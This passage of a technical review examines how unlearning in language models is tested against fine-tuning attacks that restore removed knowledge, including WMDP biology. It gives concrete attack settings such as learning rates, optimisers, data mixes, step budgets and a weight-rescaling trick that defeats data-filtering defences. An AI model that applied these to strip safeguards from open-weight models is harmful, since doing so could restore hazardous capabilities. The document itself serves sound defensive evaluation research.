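Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for a cause inside the models. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability, which estimates whether the neuron supports or opposes that answer. After unlearning with common methods, opposition to the answer had grown more than support for it had fallen. If most of the forgetting comes from this new opposition, further training on almost any data might disrupt the opposition and lead the model to give the answer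 again.

A failed attack with harmless data proves much less than a successful one. Chen and colleagues give a reason based on how gradients work. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight between input j and output i is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i\,x_j$$

where x_j is the input's activation and g_i is the gradient at the output. If the retain texts never activate input j, x_j is zero and training on them leaves that weight alone. An unlearning method could therefore block knowledge by editing weights that only forget-set text uses. The block would survive training on the retain set, but might fail as soon as the attacker had some of the forget set. Chen and colleagues add that nearly every weight matters to both kinds of text, so this protection is a matter of degree.

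Some benchmarks involve fine-tuning invented facts into a model and then removing them. Deeb and Roger found that tests on such facts can overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from the original training, a problem that affects many of the numbers below. For this reason, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) avoids two popular benchmarks, one of which is TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors.

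### One attack at five learning rates

TOFU is still convenient for studying the attack, and Chen and colleagues used it to change one setting at a time. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, and a forget set of 400 questions, 10% of the dataset. The basic attack trains the model for one pass over the forget and retain sets together, with AdamW and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

They measured recovery by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must see before it reproduces the rest exactly. If k is the smallest number of tokens that is enough, and the answer y has |y| tokens, then

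$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

For a 40-token answer, a model that needs the first 30 tokens scores 0.25, and one that needs only the first four scores 0.90.

The table includes a reference model trained without the forget set and FRP, Chen and colleagues' own method. FRP sets 3% of the weights in the model's feed-forward layers to zero, choosing those that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The last column shows the RMU model's general utility, which combines nine scores on material the model should have kept.

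| Learning rate | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP | Utility, RMU model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.581 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.584 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.587 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.592 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 | 0.550 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.445 |

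At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the RMU model appears to have forgotten the knowledge. Doubling the rate to 10⁻⁵ raises its extraction strength almost tenfold without reducing its utility. At 10⁻⁴, the attack damages the model so much that it recovers little usable knowledge. An evaluator who tried only the lowest and highest rates would have missed the weakness.

No single learning rate makes the attack strongest against every unlearning method. The attack recovers the most knowledge from RMU at 2 × 10⁻⁵, but it recovers slightly more from NPO and FRP at 5 × 10⁻⁵ than at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues ran their main comparison at 10⁻⁵, where NPO's score rises by 0.052, compared with 0.174 at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

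A simple model accounts for the general shape of these results. Xiao and colleagues treat relearning as gradient descent in a bowl-shaped loss, with the original model at the bottom. Unlearning has pushed the weights away from the bottom, and after T steps at learning rate η, the distance left in a given direction is

$$e(T) = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T\, e(0) \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}\, e(0)$$

The curvature λ measures how sharply the loss bends in a given direction, η is the learning rate, and T is the number of training steps. If ηλT is much smaller than 1, the weights barely move in that direction and the attack recovers almost nothing. If ηλ is more than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and the weights diverge. The directions with the highest curvature therefore limit the learning rate, so unlearning that lies in flat directions takes many steps to undo.

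The approximation above doesn't explain how sudden the change is. It implies that doubling the learning rate can at most double the share of the distance that the attack covers. Yet the attack raised RMU's extraction strength by 0.012 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and by 0.426 at 10⁻⁵, about 35 times as much. One likely reason is that extraction strength counts only exact reproduction. The weights can move some way back before the model gets every remaining word right, and a small further move then changes the score a lot. AdamW's rescaling of the updates may also contribute. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't assume that a low score at one rate means a fairly low score at twice that rate.

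### Changing the optimiser and the data

Chen and colleagues also ran the attack with five optimisers, all at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

| Optimiser | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP | Utility, RMU model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.445 |
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.581 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.574 |
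| Adafactor | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.274 |
| Adagrad | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 | 0.590 |

They conclude that the optimiser matters more than the learning rate. The table doesn't support this, because a rate of 10⁻⁴ has a different effect with each optimiser. With AdamW, it is five times the rate that worked best against RMU. With SGD, which doesn't rescale the gradient, it is probably far too low. When Sondej and colleagues tuned unlearning methods, they searched rates from 0.005 to 0.5 for SGD and from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for AdamW. Those ranges are only a rough guide for attacks, but 10⁻⁴ is a fiftieth of the lowest SGD rate they tried.

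Adagrad's success also looks like an effect of step size. Adagrad divides each update by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so its steps shrink as training goes on. If the gradients stay about the same size, the step at time t is roughly

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{t}}$$

Adagrad's step falls from an initial rate of 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ after 25 updates and 10⁻⁵ after 100. Those are the rates at which AdamW worked. Adagrad's result of 0.597 against RMU is also close to AdamW's best of 0.611. To compare optimisers fairly, an evaluator would have to search the learning rate separately for each one.

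For the comparison of training data, Chen and colleagues returned to AdamW at 10⁻⁵ and made one pass over each dataset.

| Attack data | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP | Utility, RMU model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set only | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.598 |
| Forget set only | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.576 |
| Forget and retain sets | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.587 |
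| Paraphrased forget set | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.075 | 0.576 |
| Equal mix of forget and retain | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.101 | 0.567 |

They attribute an attack's strength to access to the forgotten examples, but that can't be the whole explanation, since training on the forget set alone gives the attacker every forgotten example and leaves RMU at 0.038. The attacks also differ in length, because the forget set holds 400 examples and the forget and retain sets together hold 4,000. At the same batch size, one pass over both sets therefore takes ten times as many steps as one pass over the forget set. Length isn't enough either, since training on the 3,600 retain examples alone recovers almost nothing from RMU. This attack seems to need both some forget-set text and a fair number of updates. Running every dataset for the same number of steps would separate the effect of the data from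 the effect of attack length.

The particular copy of the model matters as well. Chen and colleagues used different RMU and NPO models in their main comparison, where the same attack settings gave very different results on the same 1-billion-parameter base:

| Attack data | RMU model in the main comparison | RMU model in the tests of attack settings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.056 | 0.035 |
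| Retain set only | 0.291 | 0.039 |
| Forget set only | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| Forget and retain sets | 0.701 | 0.461 |

Someone who attacked only the second model, using the retain set, might conclude that RMU removes knowledge, but there is clear evidence from the first model that RMU hides it. A claim about an unlearning method, rather than a single model, therefore requires attacks on several models made with that method.

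### Whether the order of methods survives a change of settings

Many papers compare unlearning methods under one attack with fixed settings. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) explicitly defend this practice in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. Their attack fine-tunes each model with LoRA on 50 forget-set documents for five epochs (passes over the data), using AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They accept that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, but they claim only to show how the models rank under an equal budget.

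Testing at one learning rate can still rank unlearning methods correctly if stronger attacks raise all the scores without changing their order. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the order changes. Lower scores are better, and at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ RMU scores 0.047 against NPO's 0.104. Anyone who chose RMU on that basis would have chosen the method that is much weaker at 10⁻⁵, where it scores 0.461 against NPO's 0.137.

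Ataee and Triantafillou could reply that a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ does not test the methods, because none of the models recovers forgotten knowledge at that rate. The small differences there mostly reflect how much each model had forgotten before the attack. Chen and colleagues ignore any setting in which no method's score rises by at least 0.10. Eight of their variants meet this threshold, including those with longer runs, and RMU does worse than NPO in all eight. The reply is therefore a good one as far as the learning rate is concerned, since the two methods keep the same order among rates that recover something.

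But an evaluator with a single setting may not be able to use that reply. If nothing recovers, the methods may all be robust or the attack may be too weak, and the evaluator can't tell which from the results alone. The rule also depends on which methods are in the comparison. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, NPO's score rose by 0.052 and FRP's by 0.058, so Chen and colleagues' own default setting would have failed the rule if RMU had not been in the comparison.

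Changing the data can reverse the order even between attacks that do recover knowledge. The main comparison includes a 3-billion-parameter model with the same 10% forget set:

| Attack data | GA | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Retain set only | 0.433 | 0.085 | 0.058 |
| Forget and retain sets | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.810 |

Training on the retain set raises GA's score by 0.40, so it is a real attack here. RMU ranks best against this attack and worst against the one that adds the forget set. The gradient argument above would explain this if RMU's edits were mostly in weights that the retain set hardly uses. A ranking from one dataset is therefore valid for attackers with that kind of data, and a developer who publishes the weights can't control what data attackers have.

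Ataee and Triantafillou's results have a different problem. Their attack on Llama-3.1-8B was so strong that it restored about the original accuracy for every method that had unlearned something without ruining the model. The scores below are averages over WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scores 57.0%. Two of the methods, adaptive RMU and SimNPO, are close relatives of methods described above, and DPO is the preference method from which NPO derives.

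| Method | After unlearning | After the attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive RMU | 26.3% | 56.5% | 30.2 points |
| RMU | 29.4% | 56.8% | 27.4 points |
| SimNPO | 38.8% | 56.1% | 17.3 points |
| NPO | 40.3% | 56.2% | 15.9 points |
| DPO | 51.7% | 57.6% | 5.9 points |

After the attack, all five models are within 1.5 points of each other, so ranking them by how much they rose gives almost the same order as ranking them by how far they had fallen before it. DPO rose the least because it had removed the least. To rank the methods by robustness, Ataee and Triantafillou would have needed a weaker attack that stopped while some models were still recovering.

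This also affects how to read one of their main findings. Models whose sensitivity to their weights on forget-set text changed more during unlearning tended to recover more (a correlation of 0.76 among the eight models that had not collapsed). Since recovery was nearly complete, the correlation may show only that models with larger changes had forgotten more before the attack.

Ataee and Triantafillou's collapsed models give another reason to doubt results from a single attack setting. GA had reduced Llama-3.1-8B to near chance on general questions, and the attack recovered nothing, which they attributed to the collapse. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GA had also wrecked the 1-billion-parameter model, reducing its utility to zero and its extraction strength to 0.033. One pass over the 3,600 retain examples restored utility to 0.596 and extraction strength to 0.392. The reference model's extraction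 strength stayed at 0.059 after the same training, so the knowledge had survived in the wrecked model. Ataee and Triantafillou's fifty documents may have been too few to repair the larger Llama model, although the two experiments differ in other ways. Their own results for Zephyr-7B also suggest that knowledge can survive a collapse, since GA had wrecked that model too and the attack still recovered 16.5 points.

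### How other recent papers choose the attack

Yang and colleagues try three learning rates for each kind of attack data and report the highest accuracy the model reaches during any run. In preliminary tests, attacks with forget-set questions were most effective at rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while attacks with Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, were most effective between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. A rate copied from a study that used forget-set data could therefore be ten times too high for unrelated data, and the attack's failure could be mistaken for proof that the knowledge was removed.

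Yang and colleagues also show how little forget-set data an attacker may need. In one experiment, the forget set is 5% of 664 questions about celebrities, or about 33 questions. The attacker trains the model on a tenth of them, two or three questions, and tests it on the rest. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 0% to 68.4% after unlearning with GA, 52.6% with RMU and 18.3% with NPO. Their own method, which penalises growth in the opposing neurons, held it to 14.8%.

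A model that guessed at random after the attack would score about 33%, because each question has three possible answers. Accuracy starts at 0% because the test includes only questions that the unlearned model got wrong. On this Llama model, every result with Alpaca is between 13% and 34%, so none is good evidence that knowledge came back. One result on a Qwen model is clearer: training on Alpaca after GA raised accuracy to 63.6%. But the test has so few questions that each one is worth several percentage points, even after averaging over three runs.

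Yang and colleagues' attacks on TOFU show a much larger gap between related and unrelated data. They scored how much of each correct answer the model reproduced. The score was 90.4% before unlearning and 14.0% after unlearning with RMU. Training on four of the 40 forget-set questions raised it to 88.0%, whereas training on 1,000 unrelated Alpaca examples raised it only to 20.3%. An evaluator who had only the Alpaca result might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Because TOFU has many questions about each author, the four questions may have taught the model a little about the others, but hardly enough to explain a rise of 74 points.

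Xiao and colleagues train for up to 100 epochs on WMDP, average the accuracy over windows of ten epochs, and report the highest average, because some attacks peak and then get worse. This protects against stopping too early or too late, but it can't make up for a learning rate that is too high. If large steps damage the model in the first few epochs, every window may have low accuracy.

Sondej and colleagues put most of their search into the defence. For each unlearning method, they try 30 combinations of settings and look for those that leave the least knowledge after a ten-epoch attack. This is fair to the competing methods, which might otherwise look bad for lack of tuning, but it also fits every defence to one attack. With their own method, RepSelect, Llama-3.1-8B assigns the correct biology answers a probability of 1.7% before the attack and 3.3% after it, which is a very strong result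 against that attack. They also tried an attack designed around RepSelect, which recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning. A stricter test would keep the chosen defence fixed and give the attacker a search of the same size, over learning rates as well as data.

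## How long the attacker trains and what recovery is compared with

The attacks described so far ran from about 50 steps to 100 passes over the data, and a safeguard that survives a short attack can still fail under a longer one. An evaluator can find out when it fails by testing the model at many points during a run. Plotting the model's score on the removed knowledge against the number of training steps gives a recovery curve.

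### From 16 steps to 10,000

Many unlearned models fail within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested five attacks on models' inputs and six on their weights or activations. They undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) attacked a model unlearned with SimNPO, and 32 steps closed more than half of the gap between it and the original model.

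If a short attack succeeds, the evaluator doesn't need a longer one, but the evaluator learns little from a short attack that fails, because a longer one might still succeed. For example, a 400-step version of the developers' own attack on TAR would have ended while the loss was still high.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the largest attacks in earlier papers that tried to recover dual-use biology knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. The table shows some of these and the attack from *Deep Ignorance* itself. The last column multiplies the maximum number of steps by the maximum batch size. This product is an upper limit because the two maxima may come from different experiments.

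| Attack by | Unique examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| TAR's developers | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

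The attack in the last row runs for 20 times as many steps as the one by TAR's developers, but it trains on only 2.5 times as many examples.

The same problem affects a gap that Casper and colleagues noted between developers' results and those of outside testers. Developers often report that a defence resists thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, while outside testers have found resistance to several hundred steps at most. These figures are closer than they look, since 300 steps with batches of 64 is 19,200 examples. The difference in units doesn't explain the whole gap, though, as the re-tests of RepNoise and TAR showed. Casper and colleagues add that models with longer-lasting defences tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

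### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

The longest attack in the table was on models whose training data had been filtered to keep the knowledge out. O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist of 6,178 terms by having a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strong filter deleted every training document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the final one. A weaker version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier and deleted only 4.96% of that stage's documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the remaining data for the filtered models so that every model had the same amount of training.

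They also removed 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions because three other language models could all answer them from the answer options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models scored about 34%, which is still above chance. In a second format, which hides the options from the model and compares the probabilities it gives to each answer, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general ability.

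O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it for two epochs on the biology forget set, 305 million tokens in all, with a batch size of 16, examples of up to 2,048 tokens and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models with circuit breakers and similar defences did. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breakers.

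O'Brien and colleagues ran a long attack but seem to have tried few settings for it. They attacked each model four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, all at one learning rate. The published curves show the average of the four runs, though an attacker would keep the best one. In a side experiment, warm-up made the attack steadier and slightly stronger, but it isn't among the settings listed for the main attack. The researchers say they tuned their attacks as well as they could and that other attacks would probably recover more.

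Two of their own attacks did in fact do better. One adjusted the model's activations in five layers for 64 steps, using 32 held-out questions. It was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were hidden, so it may have taught the model to guess well rather than recovered any biology. The other attack gave the model the information. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of the relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences held once the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. (Someone who can find the abstract can also read it, which limits how much the model adds.)

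The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $100 at the price assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much compute, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the bottleneck to be data instead, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That is a reasonable hope for specialist knowledge, but this attack used a public research dataset that someone else had already paid for.

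It is also unclear how far the result extends to stronger models. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full WMDP biology test, compared with 72.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and none of the models in the filtering experiment had chat training. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general behaviour. In attacks of 1,218 steps on smaller models from another group, the one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text was only slightly more resistant than the one trained on unfiltered data.

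### A re-test that rescaled the weights

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, attacked the released models again after a change that has no effect on their answers. Language models decide which earlier tokens to use by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If the attacker multiplies the query weights by α and divides the key weights by α, every product stays the same:

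$$W_Q \to \alpha\,W_Q, \qquad W_K \to \alpha^{-1}\,W_K$$

During fine-tuning, however, plain gradient descent now moves the query weights α² times more slowly and the key weights α² times faster, measured in the original units. With α = 8, each factor is 64. The rescaling therefore amounts to choosing separate learning rates for two groups of weights. It requires one pass over those weights and no training.

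They fine-tuned the unfiltered and strongly filtered models on WMDP biology for 293 steps, with three seeds.

| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

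With α = 8, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. With α = 1/24, the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the biology text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights were scaled, and that filtering may give little or no protection against tampering.

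These numbers don't fully support the second conclusion. On held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. The table also compares a filtered model with a favourable α to an unfiltered one with its original scaling, whereas a fair comparison would search α for both. Some of the rise may not reflect knowledge of biology, since picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biology test. The re-test does show that the number of steps to recovery doesn't depend only on what a model was trained on, because an easy change to the attack can shift it by more than the difference between the two models.

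### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

A model that never had a piece of knowledge will still learn it if the attacker trains the model on it for long enough. A recovery curve therefore suggests that some of the knowledge remained only when it rises faster than the curve of such a model under the same attack.

Fast recovery alone doesn't prove that a model had hidden knowledge, as a tiny example from Rosati and colleagues shows. A model has one weight, a, and predicts aX, where X is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is X itself. At a = 0 the prediction is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and one gradient step of size 1 takes a from 0 to 1, which makes every prediction correct. The model had no hidden knowledge, but its starting weight let it learn quickly.

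For small image classifiers, researchers can produce the exact reference model by retraining from scratch without the forget set. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) did this on CIFAR-10 with a forget set of unusual pictures of aeroplanes. After unlearning, accuracy on these pictures was about 50%. The retrained model also scored 50%, because it could recognise half of the unusual aeroplanes from having seen ordinary ones. The difference appeared only under attack, when fine-tuning on the retain set alone, with none of the forgotten pictures, raised many of the unlearned models to nearly 100% but left the retrained model at 50%.

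On typical pictures, the unlearned and retrained models behaved alike, since any competent classifier classifies those correctly. So the test works only on items that the reference model gets wrong.

Chen and colleagues make the same comparison for language models across attacks of different lengths. The table shows extraction strength on invented facts about authors, with training on the forget and retain sets together.

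| Epochs | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP (pruning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

After ten epochs the pruned model reaches 0.752, and the reference model, which had never seen these facts, reaches 0.365, so a good part of the pruned model's score is ordinary learning. Without that comparison, the pruning would look like a complete failure. The pruned model still improves faster, reaching 0.120 after one epoch, while the reference model takes about five. Something useful to the attacker probably survived the pruning, though much less than survived RMU.

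The size of the gap depends on how many epochs the attacker trains for. RMU leads the reference by 0.39 after one epoch, 0.81 after five and 0.63 after ten. The lead is smaller by ten epochs because RMU can't go above 1 while the reference is still rising. With enough epochs, every model would presumably reach 1 and the gap would disappear, so an attack can be too long for this comparison as well as too short.

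A model can also recover more slowly than the reference, a result that is easy to misread. Rosati and colleagues removed a task from a very small language model, which then needed 252 steps on average to relearn it, while a model that had never been trained on the task needed only 75. The unlearned model can hardly have known less about the task than the one that was never taught it, so unlearning must have made the task harder to learn. Rescaling one of the unlearned models with α = 32 cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25. Rescaling might speed up the never-taught model too, so an evaluator should run every version of the attack on both.

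*DETER* (2026) reports resistance as a multiple of the reference. Its method suppresses a subject during the original training, and the resulting models needed 1.8 to 3.05 times as many fine-tuning tokens as models trained on filtered data. This multiple is easier to interpret than a token count alone. But a multiple above 1 points to an obstacle of the same kind, and the figure could fall if someone finds a better attack configuration.

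### Identical behaviour with different recovery curves

Training a reference model for a large language model takes about as much compute as the original training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is enough to check instead that the unlearned model behaves like one that never saw the data.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a reference model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model no longer knew Korean. But when they fine-tuned it on Korean for up to 500 steps, it relearned the language much faster than the reference model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs,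 learned Korean at about the reference model's speed. The results were similar when they tried to remove multiplication and division instead of Korean.

Two models can give almost the same answers before an attack and still have very different recovery curves. The difference must lie in the weights, because one model started from weights trained on Korean and the other did not. The English-only reference had seen half as much text as the bilingual model, which might make it slower to learn anything new. In the arithmetic experiment, however, Lee and colleagues replaced the removed text with more English and got the same result.

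One possible defence uses distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs. The developer first unlearns with an ordinary method, then distils the result into a model with random weights. Across three unlearning methods, the distilled models relearned much more slowly than the models they had copied, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped RMU less on arithmetic, probably because RMU had poorly separated the skill to be removed from the one to be kept. Before distillation, the RMU model scored only 62% on the arithmetic it should have kept, compared with 80% for the best method.

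Full distillation is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned weights only partly before repairing them:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α (unrelated to the rescaling factor above) sets how much of the old model is lost. A larger α requires more repair work and makes relearning slower. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. These results come from small models and clearly separated skills. The method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, where the line between forbidden and permitted knowledge is harder to draw.

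Lee and colleagues build worst-case relearning curves by taking the highest score over several learning rates at each step count. This is better than following a single run, but if the learning rate decays during the attack, each attack length needs its own run. At step 100 of a 500-step run, the rate is still high, while a 100-step attack would have finished its decay and might score better.

### Reducing a curve to one number

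Papers usually have to summarise the curve. Write r(t) for the share of the removed knowledge that the attacker has recovered after t steps. One summary is the number of steps to a threshold c, and another is the average height of the curve over a run of T steps, which is the area under it divided by T:

$$\tau_c = \min\{t : r(t) \ge c\}, \qquad A_T = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T r(t)\,dt$$

Two hypothetical models show what each of these leaves out. The attacker quickly recovers some of Model A's knowledge, but further training recovers no more. Model B takes longer to attack, but the attacker eventually recovers nearly all of its knowledge.

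| Steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |

The curves cross at about 350 steps, so a test at 300 steps favours B and a test at 400 favours A. With a 40% threshold, B looks safer because A reaches it after 100 steps and B only after more than 300. With a 60% threshold, A looks safer because it never reaches that level. Average recovery over 500 steps is 42% for A and 31% for B, which favours B even though B recovers almost everything by the end. If both models stay at their final levels until step 1,000, the averages become 46% and 60.5%, which favours A.

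A threshold captures only when the model crosses it, and it gives no number for a model that doesn't cross within the budget. The average uses the whole curve but depends on where the evaluator stopped. It also counts early resistance in the model's favor, which matters little if the attacker can keep training.

Neither measure takes account of whether the attacked model still works. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, include this in their tamper resistance integral:

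$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\cdot\mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Safety is one minus accuracy on WMDP biology, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. The reported scores lie between 0 and 1, which is consistent with averaging the integral over the run. Safety and capability are multiplied at each step so that the score is high only if the model is safe and capable at the same time. If a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the attack, and fully capable but completely unsafe for the second half, each quantity averages 0.5. Multiplying those averages would give 0.25, but the integral is 0.

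Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked 11 models for 500 steps and measured them every 100 steps. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering, had the highest score, 0.358. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training (training against disturbed activations), 0.297 with circuit breakers and 0.145 with TAR. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the undefended baseline, scored 0.316.

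An undefended model can rank first because the integral depends on the model's starting point as well as its resistance. A model that scores 50% on the biology test and 70% on the general tests, and that the attack doesn't change, gets 0.35. That score doesn't reflect resistance, because the model had no hidden knowledge for the attack to recover. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that scores stayed stable when they varied the attack's settings, and they take this as a sign that the integral measures something intrinsic to the model. The scores may instead be stable because they depend mostly on the starting point and hardly on the attack.

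TAR's low score is ambiguous in another way. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Apparently it often failed to give a usable answer. The integral counts these failures against the defence, which is appropriate if the developer wants a model that stays useful after ordinary fine-tuning. But this can be misleading as a measure of security, because an attacker left with a broken model has failed. Attackers may be able to avoid that outcome, since Qi and colleagues avoided the early damage with a long warm-up.

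The measurements are also coarse. Each test has 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and the difference between 0.321 and 0.316 is well within sampling error. Measurements are 100 steps apart, so the curve can't show when a safeguard failed if it failed within 16 steps, as in the attacks by Che and colleagues.

An attacker can save the model at every stage and keep the best copy, so a security claim should be judged by the highest point on the curve within the number of steps the attacker can run, counting only copies that still work. In the example above, this is 50% for A and 30% for B if the attacker can run 300 steps, and 50% and 90% if the attacker can run 500. A reader can get either pair from the published curve, but not from a threshold or an average.

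## Searching the settings and reporting the worst case

The highest point on a recovery curve still depends on the attack configuration used. A 10,000-step attack with a poor learning rate may recover nothing, while a 100-step attack with a good one may recover almost everything. The evaluator therefore has to sweep the attack settings and report the worst result.

### Designing the sweep

The evaluator first decides which settings to vary and over what range. Learning rates should be sampled on a logarithmic scale, so that every tenfold interval gets the same share of the trials. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on invented facts about authors, the attack on RMU worked well at rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. In a sweep from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, that window takes up 23% of the range on a logarithmic scale but only 4% on a linear one. On a linear scale, 90% of the trials would use rates above 10⁻⁴,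 where the attack would probably do more to damage the model than to recover the facts.

The evaluator then needs a way to choose points within the ranges. A grid of three learning rates and three batch sizes takes nine runs but tests only three learning rates, whereas nine random trials test nine. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calculates that if only the learning rate matters and 5% of its range works, the grid finds a working value about 15% of the time and the random trials 37%. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed in theory and in experiments that random trials are more efficient than a grid.

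*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) also warns that random trials can have "unlucky runs" that miss whole regions. If an evaluator splits the range of each of two settings in half, creating four regions, four random trials will cover them all only 9% of the time. More trials make such gaps less likely. The evaluator can also add configurations that have broken similar defences, such as the long warm-up that worked against TAR.

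Bayesian search uses the results so far to predict which settings will do well, and picks the next trial accordingly. It often finds a strong attack in fewer runs than random search. But its trials are not independent, so the calculations below apply to it only roughly.

If a share p of the configurations succeed, the chance that n random trials include at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

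| Share of configurations that succeed | 5 trials | 40 trials | 200 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
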